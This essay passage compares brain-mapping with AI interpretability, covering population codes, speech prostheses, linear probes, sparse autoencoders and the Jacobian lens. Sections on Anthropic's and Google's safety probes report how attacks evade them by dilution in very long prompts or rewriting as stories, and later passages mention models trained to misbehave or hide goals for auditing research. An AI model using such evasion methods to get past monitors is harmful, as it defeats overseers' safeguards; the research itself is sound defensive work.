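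The addition "36 + 59" illustrates how exact the predictions are. One route in the graph uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Another estimates the sum at about 92, and together they produce 95. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

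Even so, the two routes are a real explanation, because a person can state it in a sentence or two and most of the experiments support it. The same is true of the Dallas example. Both explanations are comparable to that of the worm's touch circuit, and researchers found them much faster because they could suppress any feature without breeding an animal or aiming a laser.

But Ameisen and colleagues say that most of their graphs are difficult to turn into a succinct story, and addition is an unusually favourable case. They could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. This showed that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 + 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes about the features behind a refusal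 would be much harder to catch.

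## Population-level methods in brains and in language models

An attribution graph explains a model's answer by showing the connections from one feature to the next. Population-level methods analyze patterns of activity across many units without using those connections.

### Connections or patterns

Neuroscience's Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views differ on where an explanation should start. On the Sherringtonian view, explaining memory or decision-making requires identifying which neurons take part, what each one does to its input and where it sends the result. Sherrington explained reflexes this way, and the account of the worm's touch response has the same form. On the Hopfieldian view, the explanation starts with a space that has one dimension for each neuron. Every pattern of activity is a point in this space, and thinking is movement from one point to another. The wiring comes second,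 as the explanation for how the activity moves, just as the arrangement of molecules in glass explains the brittleness that makes a window break.

Some properties of a population don't belong to any single neuron in it. Suppose an animal should respond to a light or a tone, but not to both together. Neuron X is active for the light and neuron Y for the tone. A third neuron sums their weighted signals and fires if the total exceeds a threshold, which can't be below zero, or the neuron would fire in silence and darkness. If X's weight and Y's weight each exceed the threshold, their sum does too, so the third neuron also responds to both together. Adding a neuron Z that is active only when light and tone coincide solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 for X, Y and Z, the totals are 0 for neither signal, 1 for either one alone and 0 for both. Z makes the task possible by adding a dimension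 to the space of population activity. In monkeys doing a memory task, activity in the prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions on the trials they got wrong.

A wiring diagram is adequate for X, Y, Z and the neuron they feed, as a Sherringtonian could reply, but drawing a separate circuit for every combination an animal might need to recognise soon becomes impractical. Speakers discussed the disagreement at the 2023 CCN conference session *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. They included David Barack and John Krakauer, who favour the Hopfieldian view.

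In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues applied the contrast to AI. They likened mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view and adopted the Hopfieldian view.

### Reading a direction from three neurons

The standard example of a population code comes from the motor cortex, a part of the brain's surface that helps control movement. Hu and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Georgopoulos and others as part of the shift from studying single neurons to studying populations. Monkeys reached toward targets while the researchers recorded from their neurons. Each neuron fired fastest for reaches in one "preferred" direction and more slowly the further a reach was from that direction.

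Suppose a neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, is

rate = 20 + 10 cos(θ − p)

where θ is the direction of the reach and p is the neuron's preferred direction. Neurons A, B and C prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees. For a reach at 30 degrees, A fires at 28.7, B at 20 and C at 11.3. A's rate alone isn't enough to tell where the arm is going, because A would fire just as fast for a reach at −30 degrees.

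To combine the three, a researcher draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate minus the usual 20. A negative length reverses the arrow. A contributes 8.7 × (1, 0) = (8.7, 0), and B contributes nothing. C contributes −8.7 × (−0.5, −0.87), or about (4.3, 7.5). The arrows add up to the population vector, (13, 7.5), which points at 30 degrees.

If A fired four spikes too few, the sum would be (9, 7.5) and the estimate would be off by about ten degrees. Recording more neurons helps because their random errors partly cancel. The researcher needs to know only the neurons' preferred directions, not how the neurons connect. She can find those directions by comparing each neuron's activity during earlier reaches with the directions of those reaches.

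### Speech from 256 electrodes

Engineers now use the same general approach, with trained networks instead of arrows, to restore speech. In July 2023 surgeons implanted four small grids of electrodes in the brain of a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. He could still move his mouth a little, but strangers couldn't understand him. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turned his attempts to speak into text, which a computer read aloud in a voice like his old one.

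The grids have 256 electrodes, each of which picks up signals from one or a few neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, software uses the activity on all the electrodes to estimate which phoneme, or unit of speech sound, the man is trying to make. Language models then assemble the phonemes into words and the words into a likely sentence.

On the first day, after 30 minutes of training data, the system got 99.6% of words right with a vocabulary of 50 words. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours, it got 90.2% right with a vocabulary of 125,000. Accuracy later reached 97.5% and stayed there for more than eight months after the surgery. The man used the system for over 248 hours of conversation, including at work. In tests, he spoke at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 6 when typing with a head-controlled mouse.

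The 2023 system in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* got 23.8% of words wrong with the same large vocabulary, and needed far more training data. Its developers found that errors fell steadily as they included more electrodes, which partly explains why it helped Card and colleagues to double the number in speech-related cortex. Another participant's system was faster but less accurate, producing 78 words a minute with a quarter of them wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants.

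Nobody had a wiring diagram of the tissue. Each grid is 3.2 millimetres square and reaches 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, so the four together span about 61 cubic millimetres of brain. Mapping that volume would mean repeating the MICrONS project about 60 times, and the map would still not show which phoneme the man was attempting.

The language models account for some of the accuracy. Suppose the neural activity favours "bear" over "pear" by 60 to 40, but the man has just said "I ate a ripe". If "pear" is 40 times likelier than "bear" in that sentence, the combined odds favour "pear" by 0.4 × 40 to 0.6, or about 27 to 1. The software would then print the right word even though the decoder had ranked "bear" higher. But the language models can't supply the message, because their only information about what he wants to say is what the decoder extracts from his neurons.

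### What motor cortex encodes

Successful decoding doesn't show what the neurons are doing, and neuroscientists have argued about the motor cortex for decades. Some think its neurons represent where the hand should go, as the population vector suggests. Others think they control muscles, and that their activity matches the hand's direction because moving the hand in a given direction takes force in roughly that direction.

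In an ordinary reaching experiment, a neural population that represents force and one that represents movement direction should show much the same activity. If the arm carries no load and needs 10 units of force toward the east to move east, both population vectors point east. The predictions can differ when a load is added. Suppose a device pulls the hand north with 10 units of force while the monkey still moves it straight east. The muscles now have to pull 10 units east and 10 south, so their total force points southeast. The force population's vector would shift by 45 degrees, while the direction population's vector would still point east. In similar experiments, some motor cortex neurons changed their activity with the load, while others mainly followed the movement, so neither account alone was enough.

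A third account concerns how population activity changes over time, rather than what each neuron represents. Hu and colleagues describe later research that took this approach, including work by Churchland and others in 2012. On this account, preparing a movement puts the population in a particular starting state. The population's own dynamics then determine how the activity changes, and the muscles respond to combinations of the resulting signals. A decoder could extract the hand's direction from such activity even if no neuron's function is to represent direction.

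The speech prosthesis works whichever account is right. Card and colleagues report that the decoder tended to confuse phonemes that people make with similar mouth movements, so the activity may have more to do with moving the lips and tongue than with how the words sound. However, they did not design the decoder to test this.

Decoding information from brain activity also doesn't show that the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Artificial networks can also encode properties of language that their task doesn't require.

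A decoder may also stop working when conditions change. The man's system stayed accurate for at least 20 days without new training data, but Card and colleagues recalibrated it repeatedly to keep it accurate for months. This was fairly easy because they could check what he had meant to say by asking him or giving him sentences to read.

### From two averages to a probe

The simplest counterpart of the population vector in a language model is a difference of means, such as the persona vector that separated altruistic from non-altruistic responses.

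Suppose a researcher wants to detect requests for help with hacking, and the model has only two units at the layer she studies. Two hacking requests produce activations of (4, 1) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 2). Two harmless requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 4), with an average of (2, 3). The direction from harmless to hacking is

d = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1)

To turn this direction into a probe, she needs a dividing line, and the natural choice runs through the midpoint between the averages, m = (3.5, 2.5). The score of a new activation a is

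score = d · (a − m)

A request with activations (5, 1) scores (3 × 1.5) + (−1 × −1.5) = 6, so the probe flags it. A request with activations (2, 4) scores −6, so the probe does not flag it. The score is positive exactly when the new activation is closer to the hacking average than to the harmless one. If both groups scatter around their averages equally in all directions, this dividing line separates them as well as any line can. Real activations scatter less evenly, so researchers often train the probe's weights instead of using the difference between the two averages.

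The same direction can steer the model. Adding d to the harmless request's activations gives (2, 4) + (3, −1) = (5, 3), which scores 4. If later layers use this direction to determine whether the model refuses, it may refuse the harmless request. If they don't, only the score changes. Steering can therefore test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. The amount added also matters, since adding half of d would leave the score at −1.

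The method also picks up any other difference between the groups. If every hacking request were short and every harmless one long, d would partly measure length, and the researcher could not tell this from the calculation.

### The price of running a probe

Probes take little compute to run because the model has already calculated the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built from a small language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

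Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the newer system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. If the probe's score gets too high, the system sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and combines the two scores. The system sent about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026.

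Nearly all the remaining computation comes from that 5.5%. By the figures above, the classifier averages 0.055 × 8 billion = 440 million operations per token, over 1,000 times as many as the probe. The system still needs only 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

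Other improvements are harder to credit to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the system refused only 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% in the earlier report. But when they measured the previous generation themselves, it refused 0.073%, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The new system also had the lowest rate of serious security failures, with one in about 198,000 attempts to break it, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage system without a probe. At the two-stage system's rate, one would expect about 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would be roughly even. The results are good evidence that adding the probe saved a lot of money, but only weak evidence that it made the system safer.

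The probe does seem to add information, though. On a set of past attacks, mistakes overlapped less between the probe and the external classifier than between two external classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone.

### When the inputs change

Google has put similar probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, but some failed badly on inputs unlike their training data.

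The simplest method scores each token and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of short attacks. When the researchers placed attacks inside prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, it missed 99.1% of the attacks.

Averaging alone can cause this. Suppose an attack contains 50 tokens that score +10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (500 − 50) ÷ 100 = 4.5, so the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack.

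Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this, but it makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, which have more tokens that might score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average of the scores within each window of ten tokens and using the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
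|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The last column covers attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Although the chosen probe had solved the problem of length, it missed more than twice as many of these disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

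Training a probe on long prompts worked about as well as the new designs but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. So a probe that is nearly free to run can still be expensive to train for every kind of input it will receive.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, one of their probes has an overall error of 2.5%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models. In the best arrangement they found, the probe handles clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much. Anthropic's engineers arrived at much the same design.

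### Probes against sparse autoencoders

These failures might seem to favour sparse autoencoders, since a probe built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on something irrelevant. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. It compared probes trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's public models, with probes trained on autoencoder features.

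To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on a validation set and then uses it on new data. They asked whether adding autoencoder probes to her options would improve her results. With plenty of balanced data, she would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall. The added option didn't help on average when examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, a standard probe did at least as well as an autoencoder probe.

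The researchers then changed the inputs in eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The autoencoder probes often performed worse on these inputs than ordinary probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". One of the eight features the autoencoder probe used responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature made the probe more reliable on the changed text.

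DeepMind's disappointing result with harmful requests was therefore not an isolated case. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to find mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in the data, tasks where readable features ought to help most, and found that simpler methods could do the same. They don't rule out other uses for autoencoders.

### Concepts a model could put into words

A more recent method doesn't need labels, and its causal tests are unusually thorough. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely to say that word, immediately or later.

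They found these directions by measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The effect depends on the text, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

J is a table of numbers, because every unit at one layer can affect every unit at the other. If a direction promotes "spider" in one odd context but not in general, averaging mostly removes that effect. Multiplying a set of activations by J, and then by the model's output weights, gives a score for every word. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table. They have to calculate J only once for each layer, and each reading then takes one extra multiplication by J.

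In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activations' strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else the same. Strengths of 3 and 0.5, for instance, would become 0.5 and 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

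The same kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number of legs.

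### Readable but not used

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with a difference of means. For each unspoken middle step, such as China, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the middle steps. They then split the resulting direction into two parts, a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions for that concept fixed.

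This is an example of the problem neuroscientists have with decoding. Most of the direction found by averaging contained information about the middle step but had little effect on this kind of reasoning. A probe might read that information accurately, but using it to steer the model would work poorly.

The model doesn't always use a lens direction either. When it read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the passage's language or for a famous author in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers on some tasks and had almost no effect on others.

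The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for the words the model was about to say. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse at two-step reasoning, translation and writing sonnets. They compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, through which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

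Anthropic developed both the models and the method, and it invited outside experts to comment. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic was still revising its report while they discussed it with one of the company's researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their comments probably improved the work, but they are not an independent replication. Outsiders can try the lens on public models.

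The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate. The researchers can't make sense of some readings. They also warn against relying on the lens alone to catch a misbehaving model, because behaviour that training has made automatic might not pass through these directions.

### Guidance, prediction and explanation without a map

Population-level methods can guide research well. Recordings from the fly's compass helped biologists know what to look for in its wiring. In two models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave, the lens showed words such as "bias" in one and "secretly" in the other, even when the output looked normal. An auditor would learn from this what to ask about next, but not which parts of the model to repair. The guidance can also be very limited; Jonas and Kording's analysis of the microprocessor, for example, found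 its clock and little else.

How well these methods predict depends on what researchers want to predict. The speech prosthesis recovers new sentences, and deployed probes sort new requests quickly and with little compute, as long as the inputs resemble those used in training or testing. Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, where the right answer after each swap was known in advance. The model gave that answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Both results are far better than chance, but the method often failed, especially with numbers. The researchers also say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will depend on the lens directions.

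An experiment on mice, which Hu and colleagues describe, comes closest to a population-level explanation. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity on both sides of a region of its motor cortex predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the mouse had to act. The explanation is that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. This explanation holds up under perturbation and didn't require tracing any synapses, but it leaves out how either side holds the plan.

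The spider example has a similar gap. Gurnee and colleagues can say that the model passes through "spider" on its way to "8", and they can change the answer by changing that step. Their method doesn't show how the model gets from webs to "spider" or from "spider" to "8". To learn that, a researcher would still have to trace the components that compute those steps.

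## How far the brain-mapping precedent carries over to artificial networks

The argument from precedent gets from the cost of mapping brains to advice about AI research in five steps:

1. Complete maps of nervous systems took decades and cost a lot of money.
2. The maps gave biologists only a limited understanding of how those systems work.
3. The main reason is that working upward from parts and connections is a poor way to understand a complex system.
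4. Artificial networks resemble brains closely enough for the same costs and limits to apply.
5. Population-level methods deliver more for the same money.

If all of this is right, AI researchers should spend less on complete bottom-up maps and more on population-level methods.

### Who has argued for what

In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against bottom-up explanation without relying on connectomes. One reason they give is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that single components reveal little. They also compare a model's decision to a driver's choice between two adjacent parking spaces, which may depend on countless small influences that the driver couldn't list. They favor reducing mechanistic work rather than ending it.

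Some of the failures they list did not involve tracing circuits. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values, so the maps can't have revealed much about what it had learned. But a saliency map relates a network's input to its output without following any connections, so its failure is weak evidence about methods that trace circuits.

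The comparison with weather forecasting is also incomplete. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because temperature, pressure and humidity summarise them so well that the remaining details hardly matter to a forecast. Nobody has shown that any list of directions in a language model's activations summarises the model that well.

In online debates about AI safety, critics of interpretability have cited the Human Brain Project as their precedent instead. It is a poor one, because the project never had a map of the brain. Some of these critics also argue that the only way to learn what a sufficiently complex system will do is to run it. This may be true of detailed predictions, but it doesn't rule out useful rough ones. Someone who knows that a chess program searches many moves ahead and picks moves that lead to winning positions can predict that it will beat her, even if she can't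 predict its next move. Safety researchers mostly want predictions of this kind, such as whether a model will behave differently when it detects no sign that it is being tested.

### What held biologists back

Complete maps have been slow and expensive to make, although the price per neuron fell 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish. Nobody can explain how a whole worm or fly decides what to do, but biologists understand some smaller parts of these animals much better. They have short, well-tested accounts of the worm's touch response and the fly's compass, and a map contributed to both.

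The claim that bottom-up work was itself the problem is harder to defend. Much of the difficulty in modeling the worm's head came from missing data. Models based on the wiring predicted neural activity poorly under standard assumptions, but much better once researchers fitted them to recordings from stimulated worms. Biologists also explained the crab's pyloric rhythm in terms of individual neurons and synapses.

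The microprocessor is better evidence for the claim, because Jonas and Kording had every fact about it and still couldn't explain it. But their population-style analyses did no better, and engineers do understand the chip from the transistors up. Jonas and Kording lacked a good hypothesis, like the ring theory that fly researchers had for the compass. Lindsay adds that researchers have little direct evidence that neuroscience's usual tools are good at finding what they are used to look for. Better hypotheses and more reliable tools would help research on either connections or activity patterns, but switching from the first to the second would not provide them.

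### Where the money goes

The claim that costs carry over from brains to artificial networks depends on which costs we mean.

| Item | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the map | Years of slicing and imaging, at an estimated $200–300 million for a mouse | The developer already has the weights |
| Correcting it | An estimated $7–21 billion for a mouse | Not needed for the weights |
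| Signs and strengths | Guesses from anatomy, or values fitted to recordings | Included in the weights |
| Recording activity | Special animals and equipment, usually for a fraction of the neurons | Every unit, for the price of running the model |
| Perturbing | Lasers and genetic methods, on one animal at a time | Changing a number |
| Interpreting | Decades for the worm, and still unfinished | A few hours per prompt, with satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
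| Verifying | New experiments on living animals | Cheap experiments, but possibly a huge number of them |

Wellcome's whole estimate for a mouse and the person-years of proofreading that the fly teams reported both belong in the first two rows. A language model costs a lot to train, but its developer pays for the training to get a working product, whether or not anyone wants to interpret the model. The billions of dollars in the argument from precedent therefore have no real counterpart in AI.

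The precedent is relevant mainly to interpreting and verifying, but connectomics provides no cost figure for either. Mapping budgets leave out most of this work because it is spread across thousands of separate studies. The $7–21 billion figure for the mouse is mainly the cost of mapping its brain, so it does not indicate what understanding a language model would cost.

One complication is that researchers have to train a dictionary to find a language model's useful parts, which are features. This step resembles segmentation, and its result contains errors. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that dictionaries still reproduce activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away. A proofreader can check a suspected mistake in a connectome by going back to the images to see whether the fibre continues. AI researchers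 have no images that show where one feature ends and another begins, so they can't simply hire proofreaders to fix the dictionary.

### Why checking an explanation stays hard

Verification can be hard even when individual experiments are easy to run. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, cites theoretical results showing that fully understanding a network's circuits can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

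Backup components are one reason. Suppose either of two components can produce a behaviour alone. Switching off just one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. To rule out every arrangement of this kind, she would have to test every combination, and n components have

2ⁿ combinations.

Testing every combination of 20 components would require about a million tests, which would take 17 minutes at a thousand tests per second. At that rate, 40 components would take 35 years and 60 would take about 37 million years.

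This is the worst case, and a researcher can use a good hypothesis or an attribution graph to choose which combinations to try first. But real models do have backups. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that after researchers remove attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Google DeepMind's team lists this "self-repair" as one reason it thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.

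*Trading places* describes other ways to reach a wrong conclusion. An intervention may appear to locate a function in one part of a network when it is somewhere else, and researchers can sometimes change a behaviour by editing weights outside the part they had identified. Population-level methods can also mislead, because a simplified description of activity may fit a model's behaviour on its training data and then fail on new kinds of data, much as Google's probes failed on very long prompts. Moving to population-level methods therefore saves much more work on interpretation than on verification.

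### What makes artificial networks easier

Besides complete recordings and exact copies, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists advantages that let researchers build on one another's work. Many of them know the same car detector in InceptionV1, for example, and can start new projects from thousands of other units whose roles they understand fairly well. They can also construct an input from scratch, starting with random noise and adjusting it until a unit responds strongly. If the result is a whole dog's head, the unit probably responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur. (Hendrycks and Hiscott object that such pictures are often strange and abstract unless someone has picked out the best ones.)

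Researchers can test an explanation of part of an artificial network by building their own version of that part and substituting it for the original, which no biologist can do with a piece of a fly's brain. In one project, researchers wrote their own version of a large part of an image network and spliced it into a model. If a model still works after such a replacement, the explanation probably captures most of what that part does.

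Artificial networks also reuse their parts. An image network applies the same unit at every position in a picture, so InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons for the early stages of vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. A language model likewise applies the same weights to every word in its input.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. People designed the architecture, but not the weights. The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied was also closed, deterministic and human-made, yet the neuroscience methods they used didn't explain how it worked.

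A more useful advantage is that AI researchers can create test cases with known answers. Google DeepMind's team describes a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Jonas and Kording had to use a chip for a system whose workings they could check, and critics could reply that it was nothing like a brain. A language model with a planted goal is much closer to the systems that safety researchers care about.

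### What makes them harder

Brains are easier to study than language models in some ways. A biologist can usually match a fly neuron to its type in another fly's map, but language models have no such fixed types. If two laboratories train similar models separately, there is no reason to expect the 500th unit in a given layer to have the same function in both.

*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that brains have other advantages for researchers. Brain regions have fairly consistent specialities, so researchers know roughly what to expect from the neurons there. Spreading a computation widely also uses more of a brain's energy, which favors keeping it in one place. A fly's wiring is sparse, whereas nearly every feature in a language model has some connection to every other.

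Artificial networks can also be much larger. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind studied in 2023, has about 560 times as many weights as the latest fly map has synapses. A weight is simpler than a synapse, but a complete explanation of the model would still have to account for what all 70 billion do together.

The behaviour people want to explain has also become more complicated. Google DeepMind's team says that most interpretability methods work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that use software tools over many steps. An attribution graph covers one word of output, but a model working as an agent may write thousands of words and run several programs before it does anything worrying.

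### How long a map stays useful

Biologists still use the worm's map from 1986 because today's worms have nearly the same wiring, but a map of a language model describes a product that its developer may replace within months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each model stays at the top of its index of general capability. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From the end of that lead to June 2026, 17 other models held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks each, and none held it for 100 days. If mapping the leading model took a year, about seven others would typically have taken the lead by the time the map was ready.

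This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. People also keep using a model after a competitor overtakes it. But individual developers replace their models quickly too. Epoch AI's table lists four versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, released between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, or about one every nine weeks. One researcher working full-time for nine weeks, at three hours per graph, could study about 120 attribution graphs and expect satisfying insight from about 30.

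Some findings may outlast the model they came from. Hu and colleagues note that when circuit findings hold across model sizes, the algorithm persists but the components that carry it out may change. A similar result holds for sparse autoencoders, where two dictionaries trained separately on the same model may contain different features but cover much the same part of the activation space. In two dimensions, for example, one dictionary might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The directions all differ, but either pair can describe any point in the plane. A list of features is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than an account of the algorithm.

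Probes and steering vectors also go out of date, because each new model has its own activations, but they take less work to replace. An engineer who has kept her labelled examples can train a new probe on the next model without anyone reading a graph.

### Objections from the history of connectomics

A supporter of mapping could reply that early estimates of the time and money needed are a bad guide. Janelia's first estimate for the fly worked out to about 100 hours of tracing per neuron, while the latest map needed about half an hour of proofreading per neuron. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, expect the cost of a mouse connectome to fall from a projected $1 billion to nearer $30 million. They propose a five-year, $150 million programme to map five brains, an average of $30 million each. Both have a stake in this forecast, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone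 co-founded the organisation that set it up.

Even if they are right, the savings are in tracing and proofreading, which AI researchers never had to do. The history is still a reason to distrust any fixed estimate of how much work interpretation takes. Google DeepMind's team says researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, so spending a few hours on each graph could one day seem as dated as tracing neurons by hand. But the software that traces neurons learned from millions of human corrections, and people could usually agree on whether two fragments belonged to the same cell. Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a finished explanation, so it is much harder to train software to produce one.

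A map's main benefits may also come long after people pay for it, as they did with the human genome. Marblestone and Payne call a connectome a public good. No drug company would pay for one, because its competitors would benefit just as much. The argument is strong for the worm and fly maps, which any laboratory can use for decades. It is weaker for a commercial model whose weights only the developer can inspect, and which may be out of service before anyone finds an unexpected use for the map. A better candidate would be a model with public weights that many groups agree to study for years, as they did with InceptionV1 and GPT-2. The map's value would depend on how much newer models have in common with the one mapped.

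The most serious objection is that the worm was not a fair test of bottom-up research, because biologists spent most of the forty years without recordings to go with the wiring. This is largely right, and it weakens the worm as evidence against that approach. But since getting the recordings, biologists have improved their predictions much more than their explanations.

Language models offer a fairer test, because researchers have had both the wiring and the activity from the start. So far, researchers have explained a few behaviours well but have nothing close to a complete account of a large model. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's report on the large neuroscience conference Cosyne, Chris Olah argued in his keynote that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who can't understand the models probably can't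 understand the brain either. On that view, the precedent applies in the other direction, and the difficulty of interpreting models is a warning to neuroscientists.

### Explaining the training instead of the result

Some researchers would avoid choosing between circuits and activity patterns. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a proposal to explain a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, since its specific computations emerge from these. A programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. If brains are similar, neuroscientists might learn more from the rules of development and learning than from the finished wiring.

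The main difficulty is that the recipe includes the training data, which is far from short. The recipe also doesn't determine everything about the result, as the differences between trained versions of the fly vision model showed. Knowing how a company trained its model can therefore suggest what the model is likely to have learned, but not whether a particular copy has learned to deceive its users. The same review expresses hope for a shorter description of what makes a set of weights work. It mentions a study in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%.

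Marblestone and Payne's reason for mapping brains is closer to this position than to circuit-tracing. They are mainly interested in the circuits deep in the brain that produce reward signals and so shape what an animal learns to do. The pieces of cortex that biologists have mapped so far don't include these circuits. Comparing mice with prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, and with the highly cooperative naked mole-rat might show how evolution produces social behaviour. AI developers could then use the circuits as a model for better training objectives.

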